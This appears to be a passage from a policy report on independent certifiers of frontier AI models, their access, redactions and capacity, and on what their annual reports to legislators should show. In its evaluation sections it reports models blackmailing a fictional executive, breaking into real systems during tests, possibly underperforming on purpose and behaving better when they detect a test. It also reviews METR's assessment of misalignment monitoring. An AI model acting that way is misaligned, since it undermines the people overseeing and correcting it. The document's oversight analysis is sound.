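OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies still choose their own assessors. The agreed scope also limits what legislators can learn from independent publication, because an assessor whose scope is monitoring has no duty, and perhaps no means, to detect a dangerous biology result.

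METR's access to Anthropic has varied. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on internal materials, written answers and staff interviews. For a review of the next sabotage report, METR (2026) received the unredacted text and answers to more than two dozen questions. In October 2026 it had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. The November study of research speed drew on 11 weeks of internal data and interviews.

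The deeper assessment left the public with less to read. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, but METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable for evidence about AI R&D acceleration, but it would be a weaker excuse for hiding the results of a refusal test.

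The volume of records is a separate problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, which it found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while compiling transcripts for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

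Reading those 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take one person about 19,000 working weeks. A certifier therefore has to use AI to read them, and may have to use the model it is assessing or a closely related one. The fourth incident is also a good argument for outside access, since Anthropic found it while answering a request for records.

A certifier could report what it asked each developer for, what it received and how long that took. It could also report how many of its main conclusions rest on evidence that the developer redacted, much as METR now does. A developer might object to a public list of refusals, but the certifier could publish the number of refusals without revealing any secrets.

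### Computing power and money

METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a nonprofit evaluator. The total is a poor guide to what a certifier would have, because the money comes from donors and pays for research as well as assessments. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no pay for its evaluations, though the companies it assesses give it access and free tokens.

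Computing for standard tests is cheap. AISI's median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and at that price fifty runs in each of the invented certifier's 42 assessments would cost about $350,000 a year. Giving assessors as much AI as the developer's own staff use would cost far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Mother Jones reports that many employees use tens of thousands of dollars' worth a day. Five assessors working 200 days each would need $2.4 million a year to match the median researcher, and $20 million at $20,000 a day. A certifier with less will probably find fewer weaknesses than the developer could. It could report its testing budget, who paid for the computing, and what the developer spent on the same question.

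Some of the money has to go on security. METR had two security incidents in 2026, according to its updates. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A certifier that holds the unpublished details of 12 models would be a more attractive target. Test environments can also be a source of danger. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a faulty configuration connected the models to the open internet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure as a research priority, so a certifier can't assume that it can buy this ready-made.

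### Tests that wear out

Epoch AI, a research group, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026 it declared the hardest tier saturated, meaning that the best models now solve nearly everything in it. GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised version. When the tier opened 14 months earlier, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

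The same has happened to tests that developers use for safety decisions. Early in 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its models could automate AI research, which is a risk because the company might lose track of how fast its models were improving. Most of its tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and had all given the same answer, up to about 17% of their colleagues could still have disagreed. They also worked for the company whose models they were judging.

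By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had also saturated, and the company still rated the risk low but with less confidence, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Replacing tests takes staff away from assessments. Suppose the hypothetical certifier uses four tests, each lasts 14 months like FrontierMath's top tier, and one assessor needs 20 weeks to build a replacement. That takes about 69 person-weeks a year, a third of the certifier's capacity. The 252 person-weeks calculated earlier don't include this work. AISI needed five months for a single simulated network, so 20 weeks may be optimistic.

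A test can also stop being informative when no model fails it. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs of a scenario that left it few alternatives. By May 2026 several later models had scored zero on the original test, according to Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026). Anthropic warned that prior knowledge of the test might have affected the results. A score of zero could mean that the models became better behaved or that they learned this one scenario.

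For each test, a certifier could publish the scores of the best current model and the one before it, along with the date the test last changed. If both models score above 95%, readers can see that the test has become too easy for the best models.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is valid if it measures what the certifier wants to know. Validity is hard to establish when a model can detect that it is being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it has detected the test may behave differently with customers. Anthropic has tried to measure evaluation awareness.

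Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity to look for signs that the model regarded a situation as a test. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the awareness was connected to a particular choice the model made. In November 2026, the blogger cheema reported in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the model's audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models.

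Cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. In a hypothetical audit, a certifier finds misconduct in 1% of transcripts, all of them among the 57% in which the model did not react to the test. If awareness made no difference, the true rate is 1%. If the model would otherwise have misbehaved in the other 43% as often as in the rest, the rate is about 1.75%. In the worst case, where awareness prevented misconduct in all of the other 43%, it is 44%. The certifier can't tell which rate is right without measuring the effect of awareness. It could do so by running the same scenarios with and without the details that give the test away, and reporting the difference.

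Redwood Research argued in 2026 that assessments of whether a model is aligned, meaning that it does what its developers and users intend, are less reliable than developers claim. In its view, tests of whether a model could act harmfully without anyone noticing seem weak because the models probably know they are being tested, the testers may not be getting the models' best performance, and the models could plausibly be holding back on purpose. Deliberate underperformance would be a problem for any certifier that relies on a low score.

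In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR but was giving a personal view, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra therefore considers talk of "verifying" and "auditing" premature, especially since companies rarely make safety claims in a form that anyone could verify. Her objection has less force against a narrow certificate, because a certifier can check whether an assistant refuses 98% of a stated set of hacking requests. It is much harder to check whether the assistant would resist being switched off, and a bill that requires an IVO to verify catastrophic risk in general would require both checks.

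One way to test a certifier's methods without relying on theory is to hide known faults in a test version of a model or in its records. The certifier then reports what share its assessors found. The result covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

### METR's review of October 2026

METR's review of the misalignment chapter in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates most of these problems. The report covered February to July, and the chapter focused on a model called Mythos 5. Anthropic had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but only as a best guess.

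The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic offered employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. It suggested changes, and METR adjusted some wording but not its conclusions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely, and that the company's monitoring would probably stop the harm from most kinds of misalignment. METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and found the other arguments less convincing. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to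 think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR was also not confident that the methods behind the conclusion would detect a higher risk.

METR could not rule out that the models were misaligned, or that the tests would have missed misalignment. Anthropic listed similar limitations in the report, saying that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed and that models might have stronger covert abilities.

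If the review had been a certificate, it would have needed an early expiry date. A conclusion based on good safeguards can last as long as the safeguards do, but one based on a model's weakness lasts only until a stronger model arrives, and Anthropic had already reached Mythos 5.2 by mid-November. METR's other review of the same report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was written with far more access and contains a similar reservation. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

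Someone who read only the public report would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than METR did. This is a fairly strong reason to let evaluators see internal versions, even if they can't quote them.

### Interests behind the figures

Evaluators' accounts of their own capacity are most reliable on things they can count, such as people, weeks, refused requests and redactions. They are much less reliable on skill, because evaluators don't know what they missed. For example, Anthropic in good faith reported three incidents in July when there were four.

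Self-interest can bias what evaluators report about their own capacity, and the direction of the bias depends on who is reading. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its three lines of work and asks for money to support them in the same summary. An evaluator funded by donations benefits from describing the risks as large, its work as promising and its resources as short. A certifier that depends on fees and needs a licence benefits from describing the same resources as adequate, since admitting a shortage might lose it clients or the licence. A legislator who switched from reading METR's accounts to reading a certifier's could therefore mistake a change in incentives for a sudden improvement in capacity.

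Evaluators' need for access gives them a reason to be polite to the companies they evaluate. Mother Jones reports that critics have questioned whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. During the November study, Anthropic offered a job to a co-author, who declined. METR disclosed this and now requires staff in that position to withdraw from the work. It also reported that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time, and acknowledged that some have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

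Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. METR called Anthropic's report inadequate while it needed Anthropic's goodwill, and Cotra questioned whether auditing was ready while working for an organisation that would benefit from more of it. But the public saw the October review only because Anthropic chose not to veto it. If a company had vetoed a harsher review, outsiders might never have learned that it existed, so a certifier's count of assessments should include the ones it could not publish.

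## What an annual report to legislators would need to show

METR chose to disclose its limits, but a statute can require a certifier to do so every year. This idea appears in the 2025 version of California's SB 813, Ohio's HB 628, and the version of SB 813 that became law. The table compares the contents of the annual reports they describe.

| Matter | SB 813, March 2025 | Ohio HB 628 | SB 813 as signed |
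|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of the models, with risks and benefits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adequacy of evaluation resources and mitigation measures | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the certifier has approved | Certifications of developers and outside testers | List of every verified model and application | No |
| Combined results of assessments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remedies prescribed, and whether the company complied | Yes | Yes | No |
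| Risks outside the certifier's remit | Yes | Yes, anonymised | No |
| Methods | No | Yes | Summary |
| Changes in governance or funding | No | Yes | Yes, if relevant to independence |
| Changes to the certifier's application | No | No | Yes |

The 2025 list looks the most demanding on evaluation resources, but the California Legislature never defined adequacy or asked for a figure, so a certifier could have complied by writing that its resources were adequate. The certifier also had to audit its funding and the availability of its resources every year, but only the Attorney General received the findings.

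Ohio's list has the same weakness, but the attorney general, who sets the form of the report under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, could remedy it by requiring figures for staff, backlog and test scores as measures of "adequacy". A legislator could also compare two years' lists of verified models to see which had dropped out, but couldn't tell whether the certifier had revoked the verification or the client had stopped paying. The bill doesn't require certifiers to report how many verifications they revoked.

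A legislator could learn from the signed California report how an IVO says it works and whether its funding has changed, but not how many models it had examined or what it had found. An IVO could therefore file a complete report without having assessed anything all year.

California's Government Operations Agency could fix some of this without a new law. The statute, which GovBuddy reproduces, lets the agency decide what applicants must submit and requires each IVO to report any changes to that information every year. If the application form asks for the number of assessors, the assessments they can complete and the tests they use, the IVO would have to report a fall in staff or a replaced test. The agency still couldn't easily use the form to get a list of bad results. It must also report the findings of its working groups of engineers and safety experts to the legislature, but that report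 covers standards and criteria, not how particular IVOs perform.

### What certifiers may leave out

Suppose a certifier's draft contains this sentence: "Developer B would not let us fine-tune its model, so we don't know whether its safeguards can be removed."

In Ohio, the certifier could delete the sentence if it decided in good faith that the sentence would reveal competitively sensitive information. Developer B's rivals would want to know about the refusal, so the exception might apply. The certifier wouldn't have to explain or mark the deletion. It could also redact information to protect trade secrets, personal information or the security of a model.

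California's signed law has no exception for competitive sensitivity, but an IVO may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It has to describe and justify each redaction in any published version, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The agency and the legislature also receive redacted copies, and no clause in the law lets either of them demand the original.

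The FRONTIER Act would make it hardest for a developer to hide a refusal to give assessors access. Under the U.S. House text, each assessment report must describe any material limit on the assessor's access. The government can see the unredacted report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy that justifies each cut. If the Commerce Department, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a cut is too broad, Commerce has 30 days to review it. Journalists and members of Congress can't start that review, and the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests.

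The 2025 version of SB 813 had no redaction rule for the annual report. That might have led to fuller reports, or to yearly disputes over what the certifier could lawfully omit.

### A yearly federal report on the market

Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity to meet demand, barriers to new entrants, and threats to their independence from the AI industry. The GAO would also recommend changes in law or policy to protect that independence. The Act doesn't ask IVOs to report to Congress on their own adequacy.

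The GAO is a better judge of capacity than an IVO because it has no licence or clients to lose. It can also assess capacity across the whole market. If four IVOs each say they can take on one more developer, but all four are counting on hiring the same ten specialists, only somebody who looks at all of them will notice.

However, the section covers the supply of assessors, not the quality of their tests. An IVO market could have plenty of staff and healthy competition but use tests that every new model passes. The first report might also have little to describe, because it is due within a year of enactment. The licensing rules may take 180 days, and developers then have up to a year to hire an IVO once the first suitable one is licensed. Congress could easily receive the first report before anyone has finished a compulsory assessment.

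### How Medicare checks hospital accreditors

Hospital accreditation offers the best precedent for a useful annual figure. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety conditions. Most participating hospitals prove they meet them through a private accreditor. In fiscal year 2021, accreditors were responsible for 3,503 of the 4,272 participating hospitals, or 82%, according to the *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025) by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

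To check the accreditors, CMS sent state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The inspectors did a full survey without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then counted the hospitals where they found a serious fault for which the accreditor had recorded nothing comparable, and divided by the number of hospitals re-surveyed. The result is the disparity rate:

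disparity rate = re-surveys with a serious fault the accreditor missed / all re-surveys

In fiscal year 2019, state inspectors re-surveyed 99 hospitals and found serious faults in 48. Accreditors had missed at least one of these faults at 42 hospitals, or 42% of those re-surveyed. The latest figure for hospitals, from the next year, is 45% (18 of 40), based on visits made before the pandemic stopped the programme in March 2020. The rise is too small to show a real change, because with 40 hospitals the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 60%.

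The disparity rate depends both on how often accreditors miss serious faults and on how common those faults are. In 2019 it was only 8% for accreditors of home health agencies, which send nurses to patients' homes, about a fifth of the rate for hospital accreditors. But state inspectors had found serious faults at only 8 of the 84 home health agencies, and the accreditors had missed 7 of those 8. Among places with serious faults, accreditors missed 88% in both groups (42 of 48 hospitals and 7 of 8 home health agencies).

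### The dispute over the disparity rate

Accreditors and other commenters object that the two visits happen on different days and that a hospital can change in 60 days, so a fault that state inspectors find in May may not have existed in March. They also say that two full inspections in two months are a burden. The comments appear in *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a rule that CMS published in June. NCHR, a health research nonprofit, however, reads high disparity rates as a sign of serious problems that accreditors missed.

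The timing objection is true of some cases but can't explain most of them. If the accreditors had missed nothing, 42 of the other 93 hospitals would have had to develop a serious fault in under 60 days. At that rate, about 97% of hospitals would develop one within a year. Much of the disparity came from fire safety, including sprinklers and the walls that hold back smoke, which don't usually fail within two months.

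The rate can be harsh, because an accreditor that found four serious faults and missed a fifth counts as having missed. But it can also be generous, because an accreditor gets credit for a match even if it recorded the problem as a minor one. CMS itself cautions that a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the accreditor performed badly, especially when the sample is small.

CMS has now largely sided with the accreditors. From June 16, 2027, it will drop the second visit, and observers will accompany the accreditor's surveyors instead. The accreditor's score, called the "process disparity rate", will be the percentage of Medicare conditions requiring examination that its surveyors didn't examine. The rate averaged 10% in a pilot with 11 hospitals.

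During the pilot, observers saw some accreditors accept a hospital's word without checking it and stick to a timetable when a problem needed more time. A second visit would not have revealed either habit. But the new rate measures only whether surveyors examined each condition, so an accreditor that examined all 100 conditions and overlooked every fault would score 0%, the best possible result. People also tend to be more careful when somebody is watching. CMS worried that accreditors would send their best teams, and found few repeat teams in the pilot, but ordinary teams may still have tried harder.

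The 42% in one report and the 10% in a later one measure different things, so a legislator who saw both might mistake the change of measure for an enormous improvement in hospital accreditation. CMS would have done better to keep a small number of second visits alongside the observers, so that Congress could compare the two measures.

The rule does make failure more visible. An accreditor with an unacceptable score must send CMS a correction plan within 10 business days, and CMS will publish the approved plan. One commenter objected that this would expose accreditors to lawsuits. CMS replied that hospitals need the information to choose an accreditor.

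CMS's earlier experience shows how easier measures can mislead. It used to score accreditors on whether their letters were complete and on time and whether their database was accurate. Their average scores ran from 85% to 99% between 2017 and 2019, yet in 2019 they missed serious faults at 42% of the re-surveyed hospitals. CMS retired the measures because scores were always high. It later acknowledged that the measures were administrative and did not assess the accreditors' inspections.

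The other weakness is that the reports come late. The law requires one every year, but CMS released its figures for fiscal year 2021 in September 2025, almost four years after that year ended. Hospitals change slowly enough for old figures to be of some use, but a four-year-old report on AI certifiers would describe tests and models that nobody used any more.

### What the European survey adds

The European Commission surveys the certifiers of medical devices about the applications they receive, the certificates they issue and how long applicants wait. A similar survey of AI certifiers would show whether they were keeping up with applications, which the disparity rate can't show.

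The figures come from the certifiers themselves, so they are distorted whenever certifiers change how they count, as happened with refusals in 2025.

Average waiting times can also mislead if they leave out unfinished cases. Suppose ten developers apply in January. Six get a certificate within four months, and the other four are still waiting in December. If the certifier averages only the finished cases, it can report a wait of under four months, while the average for all ten is already over six months. Leaving difficult cases unfinished therefore makes the reported average look better. A report should also give the number of applicants still waiting and the age of the oldest case. Medicare's accreditors had to report their backlogs to CMS every month during the pandemic, and at the end of fiscal year 2021 they had 1,426 overdue surveys, 602 of them at hospitals.

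### Six tests before relying on the figures

The precedents suggest what a legislator should look for in an AI certifier's annual report.

- Each count has a denominator. "Three certificates suspended" means little without the number of certificates and assessments. For missed faults the report needs two denominators, all re-checks and the re-checks that found a fault.
- Figures are comparable between years and between certifiers. If the certifier changes a definition or a test, it reports the figure both ways for one year.
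- Somebody else re-checks a random sample, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.
- The certifier states its adverse findings and missed deadlines, including cases still open at the end of the year.
- It discloses what it asked developers for and did not get.
- It explains each redaction, and an official who can read the full text has agreed to it.

The signed California law requires only part of the last item. Ohio's attorney general could write most of the first four into the reporting form and use licence fees to pay for audits of the certifiers. The FRONTIER Act does well on access and redactions but doesn't require random re-checks.

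### What a test without failures can show

A report that passes all six tests still has to deal with residual risk. Certifiers can put a number on part of it.

Suppose a model refuses all 3,000 prohibited requests in a test. Its true failure rate, *p*, might still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

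(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a certifier runs 3,000 trials without a failure, it can fairly report that the failure rate is probably no higher than 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers send 10 million similar requests in a year, a rate of 0.1% would still mean 10,000 failures. To lower that limit to one failure, the certifier would need to run 30 million trials without any.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the model will get. Certifiers can accidentally violate the first assumption. If the 3,000 requests are ten questions reworded 300 times each, and the model treats all versions of a question alike, the certifier has effectively run only ten trials, and the bound is 26%.

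The second assumption fails for rare catastrophes. If one request in 5 million comes from someone who could use the answer to attack a water supply, a random sample of 3,000 requests has a 0.06% chance of containing at least one of these. A certifier can write such requests itself, but then the bound applies only to its imitations of real requests. Attackers also choose their requests and keep trying. If each varied attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through, and can then reuse whatever worked. The bound also counts all failures equally, whether the model gives a recipe for a stink bomb or a nerve agent.

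If a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests. Running 3 million trials instead of 3,000 would lower the bound to one in a million, but the certifier would learn nothing more about how the model behaves with customers.

For these risks a certifier can offer only a reasoned statement of what it did not test, why it still thinks the risk acceptable, and what would change its mind. METR's October review of Anthropic is a good example, because it gave its reason for accepting the "low" rating, and a legislator can see from that reason that the rating may not hold for the next model.

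Statements of which risks a certifier has and hasn't tested can't be added up or compared, and a lazy certifier could copy the same paragraph every year. But others can check whether the statements were wrong. After an incident, investigators can look up whether its cause was listed as untested, listed as tested, or not listed at all. Either of the last two findings would count against the certifier.

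### A specimen report

The invented certifier in the previous section had 12 models and fell about nine assessments short. A year earlier, it had nine models and enough staff. Suppose it does the scheduled work first and pays a subcontractor for retests, as the FRONTIER Act would allow. The figures below are also invented.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates in force at the end of the year | 9 of 9 models | 10 of 12 models |
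| Scheduled assessments completed | 18 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| Triggered assessments completed | 9 of 9 | 9 of 18 |
| Triggers still waiting at the end of the year | 0 | 2 |
| Assessments that found a serious fault | 3 of 27 | 5 of 33 |
| Result of those findings | 3 suspended, all restored | 5 suspended: 3 restored, 1 withdrawn, 1 still suspended |
| Longest time a faulty model kept its certificate after a trigger | 19 days | 131 days |
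| Random re-checks by a state team | 6; serious faults in 2, of which the certifier missed 1 | 8; serious faults in 3, of which the certifier missed 2 |
| Certified models with no failures in 3,000 hacking requests (true rate could still be 0.1%) | 7 of 9 | 6 of 10 |
| Tests that the best current models almost always pass | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Requests for records that developers refused or met only in part | 4 of 118 | 19 of 160 |
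| Share of income from the largest client | 38% | 41% |
| Redactions | None | 2, both describing attacks that still work; the state auditor has read them |

Below the table, the certifier would add two statements. The statement on adequacy might read: "Our evaluation resources were not adequate. We were 52 person-weeks short, or 1.3 assessors. Nine triggers did not get their own assessment. Seven of them waited for the next scheduled one, which found serious faults in two of the models." The statement on untested risks might read: "We did not test fine-tuned copies, attackers who spend more than $5,000, or help with biological weapons. We can't tell whether the models behave differently when they recognise a test. We consider the remaining hacking risk acceptable because none of the models completed our hardest simulated attack. We will review this judgement when one does."

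A legislator could see in ten minutes that the certifier met every scheduled deadline but fell behind on unscheduled work, and that a faulty model kept its certificate for over four months as a result. The re-check row shows two missed faults in eight re-checks, or 25%, which is worrying, but the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 65%. A state that wanted a more precise figure would have to pay for more re-checks or combine several certifiers' results.

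A less candid certifier might have claimed that its resources were adequate, but readers could compare that claim with the "9 of 18" in the third row. Under the signed California law, the same certifier could describe its methods, note that its funding had not changed, list any changes to its application and omit everything in the table except perhaps the replaced tests.

### Who would read it, and who else might

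Legislators have few technical staff, and figures are no use to them if they can't tell whether the figures are true. Some critics will conclude that the report would only make a weak scheme look properly overseen.

The state auditor is the obvious choice to check most rows. An auditor needs no knowledge of AI to check that 24 scheduled assessments took place, that nine triggers waited and that a client supplied 41% of the income. The same kind of check would have caught TRUSTe's missing reviews. Under Ohio's bill, each report would go to the state auditor as well as the legislature, but the auditor wouldn't have to do anything with it.

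The random re-checks need specialists. Eight re-checks at six person-weeks each take 48 person-weeks, slightly more than one assessor's working year. A state can afford that, but certifiers and AI companies are trying to hire the same specialists. The auditor could contract with a university that has had no recent business with the certifier.

Publishing the page could also help attackers, who would learn that two tests are too easy and that some certified models have problems nobody has examined. With only 12 models and a few developers, they might guess which models these are.

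The FRONTIER Act lets an assessor put material omitted from the public version in a confidential annex. For the specimen, the public page would give the counts, and the annex would name the models and describe the attacks. The certifier could move an attack to the public page once the developer had blocked it. Publishing the counts would help attackers little, since they can already try any model they like, but it would be much more useful to a hospital choosing a model, which would learn that its certifier is behind.

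An annex can also be used to hide embarrassing information. The FRONTIER Act limits this by requiring a reason for each omission, but it would send the annex to the Commerce Department, not Congress. A state could do better by letting its auditor read the whole annex and tell the legislature, without disclosing details, whether anything in it contradicts the public page.
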